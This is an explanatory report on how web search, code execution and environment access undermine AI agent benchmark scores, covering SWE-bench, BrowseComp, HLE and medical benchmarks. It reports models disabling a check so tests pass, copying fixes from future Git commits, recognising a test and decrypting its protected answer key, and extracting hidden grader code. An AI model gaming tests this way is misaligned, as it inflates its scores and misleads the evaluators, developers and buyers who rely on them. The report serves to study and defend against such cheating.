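# Benchmark validity when AI agents can search the web, run code and change their test environment

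## What a benchmark score is meant to show, and how tools change it

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks and a method for scoring the results. Researchers give a model the tasks, publish the share it solved, and compare that share with other models' results. Early benchmarks for language models mostly consisted of text questions. The model replied in text, and a program compared its answer with a key. Many newer benchmarks test agents, which are language models that work on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a web search, a code interpreter or a file editor, and reading the results.

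The tools that make agents useful also make them hard to measure. A system that can search the web and change files can sometimes find the right answer, or get a passing grade, without the skill the benchmark is meant to test, and its score will look the same as one earned with that skill.

### One coding task, from instructions to score

*SWE-bench* (2023) introduced a benchmark of 2,294 tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss open-source code. Each task began as an "issue", a report of a bug or missing feature, that a human programmer later resolved in one of 12 Python projects. In 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. A year later OpenAI had 93 programmers screen a large sample of them for vague descriptions and unfair tests, and released 500 that passed the screening under the name SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench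 Verified* (2024) includes one of these tasks as an example.

It concerns SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A user reports that a function called `kernS` crashes on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`, because the code refers to a variable before giving it a value. The agent gets the text of this report and a copy of SymPy from before the repair. The harness is the software that hands these over, supplies the tools, runs the agent and passes its work on for grading. (Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* splits this into an evaluation harness, which runs and grades the tasks, and an agent harness, which handles the model's tool calls. Where nothing hangs on the difference, one word will do.)

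The agent might now search the code for `kernS`, reproduce the crash, edit a file and try the expression again. The test environment is all the files, programs, services and network connections the agent can reach. A sandbox, usually a container or a virtual machine, should keep the agent inside that environment. An affordance is anything the setup lets the agent do, such as run code or search the web. The harness records every message, tool call and result in a transcript.

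When the agent stops, a grader scores its work. The grader can be a set of tests, a script or another model. SWE-bench uses two groups of tests that the harness does not show to the agent. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail on the broken code and pass once it is repaired. For SymPy, such a test runs `kernS` on the expression from the bug report and checks the result. "Pass-to-pass" tests pass both before and after a proper repair, so they catch edits that break something else. The task counts as solved only if both groups pass. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the 500 tasks in August 2024, and Anthropic later reported scores above 80% for language models.

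A score of 80% literally means that the tests passed on 400 of the 500 tasks after the agent finished. People want to conclude from this that the agent can repair four in five bugs of this kind. That conclusion needs an argument linking it to the score, and validity means how good that argument is.

### Validity, with and without tools

Construct validity is the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the thing a test is supposed to measure. The concept comes from psychology, where nobody can observe a trait such as personality directly. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply it to language models in *Measuring what Matters*. They break a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it and a metric that scores the task, and then examine the claim the benchmark's makers draw from the result. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical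 reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Of the 445 benchmark articles that they and their reviewers examined, only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity.

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) summarises an account of validity that Messick proposed in 1989 and Kane later refined. On this account, validity lies in the evidence and assumptions that connect a measurement to its interpretation and use, not in the test itself. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) likewise has evaluators state their claim explicitly before they try to validate it. The exact claim matters when a system can use tools. For example, a high score on a trivia quiz taken with a search engine is decent evidence that the system can find facts, but poor evidence that the model knows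 them.

Suppose someone writes 500 new mathematics problems and posts them online with full solutions after a model's training has ended. Without tools, the model can only answer correctly by solving a problem or guessing luckily. With a browser, it can search for the solutions. With a code interpreter on a machine where someone left the answer key, it can open the file. If it can also write to the folder that holds the grading script, it may be able to change the script and pass without solving anything. With this kind of access, the score is no longer good evidence of mathematical ability, even though the problems, answer key and metric are the same.

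For agents, validity depends on whether the agent needed the intended capability (the ability that the benchmark's makers say the score measures) to earn the score. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls this internal validity, which is how soundly one can infer capability from the score. External validity is how soundly one can infer usefulness in real work from that capability. An agent may be an excellent debugger on the benchmark and still produce code that no project would accept, which is a problem of external validity.

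Scores can also be too low. One SWE-bench task required a warning message whose exact wording the project's programmers had settled in a discussion the agent could not read, so a correct repair would fail. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 recorded failures of agents that operate browsers and desktop software, and judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. Their sample contained no recorded successes, so it can't be used to estimate how many passes were undeserved.

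### What evaluators call cheating

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tests AI models for the government and searched its own records for passes that models had not earned. Hamin and Edelman give CAISI's definition of cheating in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. A model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the task works in practice, "solving the task in a way that subverts the validity of the measurement". They sort the cases into two classes.

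Solution contamination occurs when an agent finds information during the test that gives away the solution. Every bug in SWE-bench Verified is old, so the repaired code is public. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations* shows OpenAI's o3 model downloading a newer version of the function it was supposed to fix. A programmer fixing a new bug has no newer version to consult. Finding the existing repair takes some skill, possibly an important one, as Kirgis and colleagues grant, but it is a different skill from debugging. When a web search returns the test question or its answer, this is usually called search-time contamination.

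Grader gaming means satisfying the grader without fulfilling the purpose of the task. This can happen when the evaluator wants a bug fixed but the grader can only check whether the tests pass. In one of CAISI's runs, OpenAI's o4-mini had to repair code in which an internal check failed under certain conditions. The model switched the check off, and the tests passed. CAISI found such successes at a rate of at most a few per cent on any benchmark it reported, though it gives its counts as lower bounds.

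CAISI's definition of cheating depends on what the evaluator intended. NIST's *Background* to the same investigation says explicitly that a model can cheat without breaking a stated rule or understanding that its solution was unwelcome. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, instead counts actions that are outside the task's scope or that the rules forbid, and its published rates include both successful and failed attempts. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, uses "cheating" only for people who tamper with a submission, for instance by including solutions in their agent, and "reward hacking" for cases where the model itself finds a loophole.

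Evaluators still disagree about whether looking something up counts as cheating, so one organisation's cheating rate may not be comparable with another's. "Shortcut" is a more neutral word for any way to earn the score without the intended capability, whether or not a rule forbids it. Looking something up weakens a claim about unaided problem-solving equally under either name.

Both of CAISI's classes differ from training contamination, in which test items were already in the model's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares this to giving students the exam and its answers in advance. OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and found that for some tasks each could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem statement. A solution to one task needed a parameter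 named `edit_only` to pass the hidden tests, though the task description did not explicitly require it. GPT-5.2's reasoning still mentioned the parameter and roughly which software version introduced it. OpenAI has stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores.

With training contamination, the answer is already in the model's weights, so the contamination affects a test without tools just as much and leaves no suspicious tool call in the transcript. With solution contamination, the agent gets the answer from its environment while working, which can happen even if the benchmark is newer than the model. A remedy for one may therefore do nothing for the other. Cutting the network connection does not remove a memorised repair from the model's weights, and writing new tasks does not help if their solutions are online by the time the agent runs.

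### From an exposed answer to a misleading score

CAISI's classes describe what an agent did, while *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the benchmark. It treats the whole path from task to score as a protocol with four parts, P = {E, I, S, V}. E is the environment the agent works in. I is the information flow, meaning what the agent can learn and what should stay hidden from it. S is the scoring function. V is the verification mechanism, which supplies evidence that the agent earned its credit in a way that fits the claim being made.

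In the SymPy task, E is the container with the code, I is the restriction that the agent sees the bug report but not the tests, and S is the rule that both groups of tests must pass. V would be something like a reviewer reading the transcript to see where the fix came from. According to Kirgis and colleagues, most agent benchmarks report only passes and failures, which leaves V nearly empty. Shao and colleagues consider a protocol valid when an agent cannot succeed without the intended capability.

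In their account, validity fails in three steps: expose, exploit, mislead. The protocol exposes something that can affect the score and that the agent was not supposed to have, such as a connection to a later release of SymPy. The agent exploits this by copying the fix from that release. The result misleads when the tests pass and the leaderboard records the bug as solved.

Keeping the steps apart helps an auditor avoid some easy mistakes. If hidden tests are left in a readable folder but the agent never opens it, the agent writes the same repair it would have written without them, so its score is still valid. The score is also valid if the agent opens the folder but nothing in it influences the submitted work. The folder is still worth deleting because a later, stronger agent may use it, but its existence is no reason to discard results from runs it didn't affect.

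A score can also mislead even when the agent does nothing strategic. Shao and colleagues describe a case in WildClawBench, a benchmark of long real-world tasks, in which an empty submission received full credit. The transcript would show no scheming, because the fault was in the scoring path. CAISI's definition fits such a case badly because it requires a model to exploit something, which is a good reason to examine the protocol as well as the agent's conduct. Ordinary searching or file-reading can also comply with every rule and still spoil the measurement.

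To put a size on the damage, they subtract:

G = S_exploit − S_intended

S_exploit is the score the agent obtained with the shortcut, and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. The difference between them, G, is called the "mislead gap", or more plainly, score inflation. In one constructed case, a program has to infer from data which variables cause which others, but the software that generated the data happened to list causes before their effects. A submission that relied on this order scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 without it, so G is 0.621, which is nearly the whole score.

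S_intended is difficult to measure. An auditor can repair the benchmark and run the agent again, remove the shortcut in a controlled comparison, or find a fair baseline from runs without the shortcut. Without one of these, an auditor can show that an agent used a shortcut but cannot say how much it gained. Counting shortcuts is not a substitute, because G is zero on a task where the agent looks up an answer that it would have worked out anyway.

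### How a small shortcut reverses a ranking

For example, two agents might attempt a benchmark of 200 tasks. Agent A solves 100 by its own work and finds the answers to 10 more that it could not have solved. Its reported score is 110 out of 200, or 55%, but its real score is 50%. Agent B solves 104 and finds no answers, so it scores 52%. G is 1 for each of the ten answers A found, which adds 5 percentage points to A's score over the whole benchmark. As a result, A leads B by three points instead of trailing by two.

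If the ten tainted tasks are discarded from A's record, A still beats B, with 100 out of 190, or 52.6%, because A would have failed all ten. Counting them as failures ranks the two agents correctly here, but it would underrate an agent that could have solved some of them.

Even without inflation, gaps of two or three points on 200 tasks mean little, because the standard error of each score is about 3.5 points (the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 200). Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Adding tasks reduces random error but doesn't remove inflation. With 20,000 tasks and the same behaviour, A would still score five points too high, and the narrow error bars could give readers false confidence in that score.

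B may have had the same web access as A but not used it to find answers. NIST points out that the benchmark then unfairly penalises the agent that kept closer to the intent of the task. According to NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, a score may partly measure how ready a model is to exploit ambiguous rules. The difference may also come from how evaluators set up the test. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without. The benchmark's documentation gave no clear preferred setting, so CAISI learned of the difference by reading their transcripts.

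### Who relies on the scores

A company that wants an agent to fix bugs and chooses A over B because of the published scores has bought the weaker agent. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance released for comment in early 2026, lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. Researchers also depend on scores, because benchmarks help determine which changes to a model count as improvements and therefore which ideas get pursued.

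Developers also use benchmark scores to decide how dangerous a model might be and what safeguards it needs. In 2024 OpenAI was using SWE-bench as one of several indicators of risk from autonomous models under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking catastrophic risks. An inflated score can lead a developer to place unnecessary restrictions on a model, and a score that is too low can lead it to release a dangerous model without enough safeguards.

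Cheating can make a benchmark score hard to interpret, as METR, an independent evaluator, found in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it tested before release. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had run on the same harness. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was so wide because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data left.

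METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was below the level at which OpenAI's framework treats AI self-improvement as a critical risk. It based that judgement instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

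## Finding the answers on the web

Search-time contamination usually starts with an ordinary search. Suppose an agent receives an obscure chemistry question from a published benchmark and puts most of the question into its search query. Search engines rank pages partly by how closely their text matches the query. If somebody has posted the benchmark's data file, or a paper quotes the question as an example, that page may therefore appear above every page about the chemistry. The answer tends to be right beside the question, so the agent reads it and submits it, and the grader marks it correct.

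An agent can find a benchmark's answers on the web without knowing that it is taking a test. If anything, this is more likely with obscure questions, because a search returns few relevant pages other than the one that copies the benchmark.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. Tongyi Deep Research, an Alibaba agent that searches and reads web pages over many rounds, was partway through a medical exam question when it reached a page on the homework site Chegg that contained the question and its answer. It dropped its own line of reasoning and gave the answer it had found. In an example from *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), an agent from the search company Perplexity had already worked out a wrong answer when it found the official one in a copy of the dataset and submitted that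 instead. Score inflation is unusually easy to see in this example because the transcript contains both the answer the agent reached by itself and the one it copied.

### What a leak on 3% of questions does to a score

In mid-2025, Han and colleagues at Scale AI, an AI data company, ran three Perplexity agents (Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research) on three benchmarks written for models without web access. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 expert-written questions across many subjects, SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. They ran GPQA four times. They logged every page the agents retrieved, and counted a question as contaminated if any page retrieved for it had a Hugging Face address containing the benchmark's name. Hugging Face is a site where AI researchers share models and datasets.

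On HLE, each of the three agents retrieved such a page for about 3.4% of questions. The rates were 1.0–1.2% on SimpleQA and 1.9–4.2% on GPQA. The creators of HLE and GPQA require people to request access on Hugging Face, but other users had re-uploaded the data without that restriction. Some had also removed the canary string, a marker meant to help developers keep a file out of training data.

The agents did better on the contaminated HLE questions than on the rest, by more than 10 percentage points for Sonar Pro and about 20 for Sonar Deep Research. That comparison is weak evidence by itself, since the contaminated questions might have been easier. When Han and colleagues reran those questions with Hugging Face blocked, accuracy fell by about 15 points.

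The effect on the whole score is the share of questions affected times the drop in accuracy on those questions:

inflation of the whole score = 3.4% × 15 points ≈ 0.5 points

For Sonar Pro on HLE, that means 84 contaminated questions, of which it would get about 13 fewer right without the leak, lowering its score by about half a point. The leak could have raised its score by at most 3.4 points, if it had answered all 84 correctly with the leak and none without it. The standard error for a score near 20% on 2,500 questions is about 0.8 points, which is larger than the half-point difference. Han and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o3 led its o4-mini on HLE by only 2.2 points. Half a point would not have reversed that lead, but it could change the order of models with closer scores.

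Hugging Face was probably not the only source of leaks. When Han and colleagues limited searches to pages older than the benchmark, scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell, most clearly for Sonar Deep Research on HLE. Pages published later, such as copies and commentary, may have contained answers. But some later pages are legitimate research that an agent is entitled to read, and Perplexity's date filter relies on metadata that many pages lack, so I consider this result suggestive at best.

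GPQA scores barely changed under any of these conditions, even with search turned off. Without search, the agents could already answer most of the questions they got right with it, so finding a copy of the answer key helped little. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. Han and colleagues suspect that those companies' retrieval tools could not read the site's dataset previews. If so, the contamination rate depended as much on the search tool as on the model.

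Leaks can be much more common than 3%. BrowseComp is an OpenAI benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers take long web searches to find. In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) ran five openly available agents on it. They looked for runs in which a query or page request pointed to benchmark material and a judging model confirmed that the returned text closely matched the question. They then blocked those pages, along with local files that might hold answers, and measured accuracy again.

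| Agent | Runs with a leak | Accuracy on those runs, open → blocked | Whole score, open → blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% → 51.9% | 71.3% → 70.8% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% → 76.2% | 64.2% → 64.1% |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% → 75.4% | 70.2% → 69.6% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% → 62.2% | 68.6% → 65.9% |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% → 46.5% | 63.4% → 58.3% |

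For Agents-A1, the same multiplication gives 11.2% of 45.1 points, or 5.1 points, which is exactly how much its overall score fell. Apodex-mini encountered leaks more often than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but its score fell less without them because it could answer most of the affected questions anyway.

With the leaks open, Agents-A1 also scored higher than Pang and colleagues' own agent, Glasseeker-9B, which got 61.6%. It scored lower than Glasseeker-9B once the leaks were blocked. Pang and colleagues have an obvious interest in that result, and their filter also blocks some GitHub and Hugging Face pages that could hold legitimate evidence, which may account for part of the drop. Still, a five-point drop is hard to explain by that alone, because the agent had been reaching benchmark material in one run out of nine.

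### Reaching an answer without needing it

Wang and colleagues sort search-time contamination into three types, in increasing order of severity:

- **Benchmark metadata leakage:** the search results include an address that points to the benchmark or to a site that hosts test material. The agent has not yet opened the page.
- **Question-context leakage:** the agent retrieves a page with the question's wording, or the passage behind it, but without the answer.
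- **Explicit answer leakage:** the agent retrieves the question and its correct answer together.

They detected the first type by checking web addresses against a list of keywords, the second by measuring the longest stretch of text shared by the page and the question, and the third with a judging model. On 160 hand-labelled questions, the judging model caught 83% of the explicit leaks and had no false positives.

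Their main experiment tested Tongyi Deep Research on 6,803 questions from six medical benchmarks. Medical exam questions circulate widely on revision sites, flashcard collections and forums, so one would expect a lot of contamination. On MedMCQA, a 2022 collection of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent retrieved explicit answers to 507 of 2,089 questions, or 24%. On MedXpertQA, released in 2025, it did so for 23 of 2,450, or just under 1%.

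Explicit leaks of the answer had a large effect. On MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, the agent had the right answer 8% of the time in the round when it encountered an explicit leak, and 90% of the time in the next round. The 8% figure is low partly because rounds in which the agent gave no answer counted as wrong. Milder types of leakage had no consistent effect. On five of the six benchmarks, the agent took longer to reach the right answer when it encountered metadata leakage.

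The keyword list may partly explain that. It includes all of GitHub and words as common as "question" and "test", so the address of a page about blood tests could match. An agent struggling with a hard question also runs more searches, which gives it more chances to hit a keyword.

The headline result, that contamination inflates performance by up to 4%, should therefore be read with caution. It comes from HLE-149, a carefully checked set of 149 biology and chemistry questions. The agent scored 24.83% on the full set and 20.78% on the 77 questions without metadata leakage. This comparison assumes that the questions with and without leakage are equally hard. The agent retrieved an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions. Even if it would have failed all three unaided, they account for at most two of the four percentage points. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent instead did better on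 the questions without metadata leakage.

Leaked answers probably inflated the agent's score more on MedMCQA than on HLE-149. The agent got about 95% of the MedMCQA questions with explicit leaks right, and about 85% of the others. If it would also have scored 85% on the leaked questions without the leaks, they added about 2.5 points to its overall score. If it would have scored only 72% on them, its score with search turned off, the leaks added more than 5 points. Finding out how much they added would require a rerun with the leaks removed, as Han and colleagues did.

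An agent can find many of a benchmark's answers online without raising its score much. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited a page containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks are unlikely to have added more than a couple of points. On a benchmark that the agent found difficult, the same exposure could have accounted for most of its score.

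### When the agent recognises the test

An agent can also search for the benchmark itself. In one transcript from Pang and colleagues, an agent wrote that its question was "from a dataset (likely a benchmark)" and searched for the exact wording. It found the official answer, but it had already found the same answer in independent sources. Another agent opened a GitHub discussion where a user had corrected BrowseComp's answer key. The agent repeated the correction in its reasoning, but the grader still failed it.

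BrowseComp's answers are public only in encrypted form, which keeps them out of ordinary search results. *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, describes how the model, which Anthropic released in February 2026, detected that it was being evaluated, identified the benchmark and obtained the protected answers.

Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp both as a single agent and as a team in which one agent delegated research to others. After improving its detection of cheating, Anthropic corrected both scores in its *System Card* (2026) for the model. In the team setup, the new check flagged 11 questions that the model had solved in an unintended way. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the model still got eight right. Its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, a loss of three questions out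 of 1,266. For the best single-agent setup, the check flagged three more solutions. Anthropic marked them wrong without a rerun, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%.

These counts cover every kind of unintended solution, including ordinary leaks, so the model may have obtained protected answers in only a few of the flagged runs. The effect was small because the 11 questions made up less than 1% of BrowseComp and Opus 4.6 could answer most of them without help. The single-agent correction may lower the score slightly too much. If the model would have solved those three questions as often as it solved the 11 on the rerun, it would have answered about two of them correctly.

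Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, lost somewhat more. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, the team setup also had 11 flagged questions, but only five stayed correct on the rerun, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. The single-agent score fell from 74.72% to 74.01% after Anthropic marked nine solutions wrong. A weaker model should gain more from each leak, but the difference between eight and five answers staying correct out of 11 is too small to establish that.

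The behaviour changed the BrowseComp score by only a quarter of a point, but it could matter much more on other benchmarks. Encryption stops search engines from displaying the answers and people or agents from reading them by accident. It offers much less protection against an agent that can identify the test, find its published files and run code. Any benchmark that publishes its answers behind similar protection has the same weakness. If an agent could solve almost none of a 200-question benchmark unaided, obtaining 11 answers this way would add about five points to its score.

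### Why blocklists leak

The usual defence is a blocklist, a list of addresses that the harness stops the agent from searching or opening. Anthropic's blocklist for Opus 4.6 on HLE has 27 patterns, and the harness blocks any address that contains one of them. Some patterns cover whole sites, including Hugging Face and several homework-help services. Others cover single pages, such as a post on X, a Hacker News thread, and a few blog posts and news articles. Two research papers account for six of the patterns because each is available in three formats on the same site.

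Entries this specific suggest that somebody found the pages one at a time. The list can't include a page nobody has found yet, and it doesn't block a copy of a listed paper at a different address. Anthropic therefore had another model review every transcript for signs that the agent had retrieved an answer, and people checked the cases it flagged. An improved version of this review later found three more cases, which lowered the HLE score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

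Mirrors add many addresses to a blocklist. *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on real AI research problems, blocks 160 addresses for five tasks. Of those addresses, 31 are mirrors or archives, and another 16 belong to sites that collect academic papers from elsewhere.

Research on benchmarks also creates new leaks. Pang and colleagues found agents taking answers from the example tables of evaluation papers and from published logs of other agents' runs. A log can be worse than an answer key, because it may also contain the searches and evidence that led to the answer. Han and colleagues blacked out the answer in their example but released their complete logs so that others could audit the results. Pang and colleagues print several BrowseComp answers in their paper, so it also needs to be blocked. Outside auditors need transcripts, and I don't see a way to publish them in full without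 some risk of leaking answers.

Blocking a page doesn't always hide its contents, because search engines show a short extract under each result. In one of the BrowseComp runs, that extract included the official answer, so the agent didn't need to open the page. Pang and colleagues therefore filter queries and search results as well as page requests. They reject any query that names a benchmark, but this rule doesn't catch queries that repeat the question without naming a benchmark.

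Near-duplicate questions are even harder to deal with. A revision site may list the same exam question with its options in a different order, or change the patient's age but keep the diagnosis. Wang and colleagues told their judging model not to count altered questions as contamination, a sensible way to avoid false alarms. But a worked solution to an almost identical problem can reveal most of the reasoning, and neither an address filter nor an exact text match will catch it. It is also unclear where contamination ends and research begins, since doctors look up similar cases as part of their work. Agents have found online walkthroughs for the hacking challenges in Cybench and the source papers behind questions in Frontier Science, which raise much the same difficulty.

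A filter also has to cover every route to the web. *TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 70 questions about old US Treasury records. The agents had to find the right volume among 1,435 scanned files, read the figures from the page images and reply with one exact number. Web search was off, but the agents could still reach the network through a command line.

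Tambi and colleagues audited all 27 passing attempts that had contacted a site outside the archive. In 13 of them, the agent had taken its figures from another copy of a volume, from a statute or from the benchmark's own materials, and Tambi and colleagues counted those 13 as failures. Counting them as passes would have raised the average score across all 2,100 attempts by only 0.6 points. If all 13 had been among a single agent's 210 attempts, they would have raised that agent's score by about six points, which is more than the gap between the two best agents.

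Some of those 13 answers would be acceptable at work, where an analyst with a blurry scan might well look for a cleaner copy, but they don't show that an agent can read the scans. Auditing only the passing attempts was enough to correct the scores, since a failed attempt gets no credit regardless of where its numbers came from.

A much broader blocklist starts to change the task. Blocking all of GitHub removes software documentation along with answer keys, so an agent may fail a question because the filter hid legitimate evidence. Evaluators could then mistake the lower score for proof that the agent had been relying on leaks. To check for this, they can run the filter on questions where the agent encountered no leak. If accuracy falls there too, the filter is also removing legitimate evidence.

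Even with a perfect filter, the score partly reflects what the model can answer without searching. Pang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the BrowseComp questions with no web access or local files, and it answered up to 28% of them. An agent that already has a good guess can use the web just to confirm it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) addresses this problem.

The opposite approach is to allow only approved sources. Valyu Deep Research, a commercial agent, searches curated collections such as PubMed, the database of biomedical papers. Wang and colleagues gave it 100 MedQA questions and found no leaks. They then gave it 100 questions from PubMedQA, a benchmark written from PubMed abstracts, and found contamination in 65 (the main text of their paper puts the rate at 78%). An approved source can still contain the answers to a particular benchmark, so evaluators have to check the approved list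 against the origin of each benchmark's questions.

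## Reading answers left inside the test environment

An agent with no web access can still find the answer if the task's creator left a copy in the test environment. Tasks made from real software are especially prone to this, because the solution already exists and programmers keep old and new versions of their code together. SWE-bench is the best-documented case.

### How SWE-bench tasks came to contain their own fixes

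Each SWE-bench task comes from a proposed code change, called a pull request, that a software project accepted. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs AI evaluations, calls the human-written fix in that pull request the "gold patch".

The projects store their code in Git, a version-control system. Each saved version is called a commit, and anyone who copies a project normally gets all its commits up to that day. In July 2025 Epoch AI examined the script that prepares one of the tasks from Django, a web framework. The script copied the whole project from GitHub, reset the files to the commit before the repair and removed the link to GitHub. The version history took up 291 of the 330 megabytes that this step added.

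Resetting the files doesn't delete the later commits, which can stay in the history, and the tags for later releases may still point to them. An agent could therefore find a version without the bug and copy the fix offline. Epoch's engineer pointed this out but thought it unlikely to be a problem with the models of the time.

In early September Jacob Kahn, a manager at Meta's AI research lab FAIR, reported "multiple loopholes" in SWE-bench Verified on GitHub, according to The Star's *Popular AI model performance benchmark may be flawed, Meta researchers warn* (2025). Agents had been searching the repository history and finding future commits. The benchmark's maintainers said the code they had written to hide those commits had not been enough. They also said the leak had affected only a tiny fraction of runs, but Kahn's team had done only a quick preliminary search and had no automatic way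 to check older transcripts.

The maintainers then removed future commits from the task images, which are packaged copies of each task's environment. Jain notes in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by the coding-tool company Cursor, that they did further clean-up in early 2026.

The SWE-bench maintainers also checked past submissions for copying, using a script described in a November 2025 post (SWE-bench, 2025). The script tests whether every block of code in the gold patch appears word for word in the agent's patch, ignoring comments. Submissions to SWE-bench Verified matched on an average of 6.7% of tasks, or about 34 of 500. Apart from one outlier, no submission matched on more than 13%. The outlier's file contained predictions for 2,236 tasks instead of 500, and its match rate on the correct 500 was 3.2%. The maintainers now plan to question any submission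 that matches on more than 20% of tasks.

The check can catch wholesale copying, but it can't determine whether an agent copied a particular fix. Two programmers may write the same one-line fix independently, and a model may have memorised the fix in training. If an agent copies a fix and renames a variable, its version won't match the original.

### IQuest-Coder-V1's corrected score

In early 2026, IQuestLab released IQuest-Coder-V1, a family of open coding models, with a reported score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (77.2%) and GPT-5.1 (76.3%). IQuestLab had also published its transcripts, and readers found that the model had looked up future commits containing the fixes. According to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, IQuestLab had used outdated images of the test environment. When it repeated the evaluation in the official environment, the model scored 76.2%, just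 below both other models.

The correction amounts to 26 tasks out of 500. The model may have copied many more fixes, since it could presumably solve some of the same tasks unaided on the second attempt. If it had copied only those 26, the maintainers' check would probably have missed the copying, because 26 exact copies plus an average submission's 34 matches is 60, or 12%, well under the 20% threshold.

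### The same leak in newer benchmarks

OpenAI has since dropped SWE-bench Verified because of training contamination, but switching to a newer benchmark doesn't solve the version-history problem. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that evaluators later found the version-history problem in SWE-bench Pro, Multi-SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench.

The effect can be large on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of coding tasks. A model that Jain used to review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 classified 9% as taking the fix from the version history and 57% as taking it from the public web. When Cursor blocked access to both, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 fell by less than a point. Because Cursor blocked both sources at once, these figures don't show how much access to the history alone raised scores. If only the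 web had been blocked, agents might have taken the fix from the history in far more than 9% of runs.

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited passing runs at Scale AI in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* and found that access to reference solutions through Git history was a major recurring problem. For each comparison, they used only SWE-bench Pro tasks that every model had passed, and counted a model as cheating on a task if any of its passing runs involved deliberate cheating of any kind. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated on 12 of 49 tasks, and the later Claude Fable 5 cheated on 36 of the same 49. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.1 cheated on 2 of 104 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 71.

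The newest models broke the trend. Fable 5.1 cheated on 4 of 36 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on none of 96. Fable 5 had cheated on 24 of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, so the drop isn't mainly due to a different selection of tasks. Part of the drop could come from the setup, because Luo and colleagues did not give every model the same access to the history and the network.

Such a leak can also teach a model to look for answers, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Developers often train coding agents on tasks built like those in SWE-bench. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment with uncleaned images in which Qwen3-32B tended to earn its reward by looking at future commits.

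### Copies outside the version history

Deleting future commits leaves other copies of the solution in place. Building or installing a project often saves a second copy of its code in another folder. In tests for *Maco-RL* (2026), a system for training agents, a model copied the missing code from a folder of build output. In another run, it copied the code from a parallel source folder and then fixed the resulting import errors.

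A newer release of the software can contain the fix too, and CAISI found that o3 installed one to read its code. Even a program whose source code the agent can't read may reveal that a fix exists. Jain describes a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a tool for processing data. The image included a version of jq from after the fix, so the bug didn't occur when the agent tried to reproduce it. The agent concluded that the bug had already been fixed and went looking for the fix.

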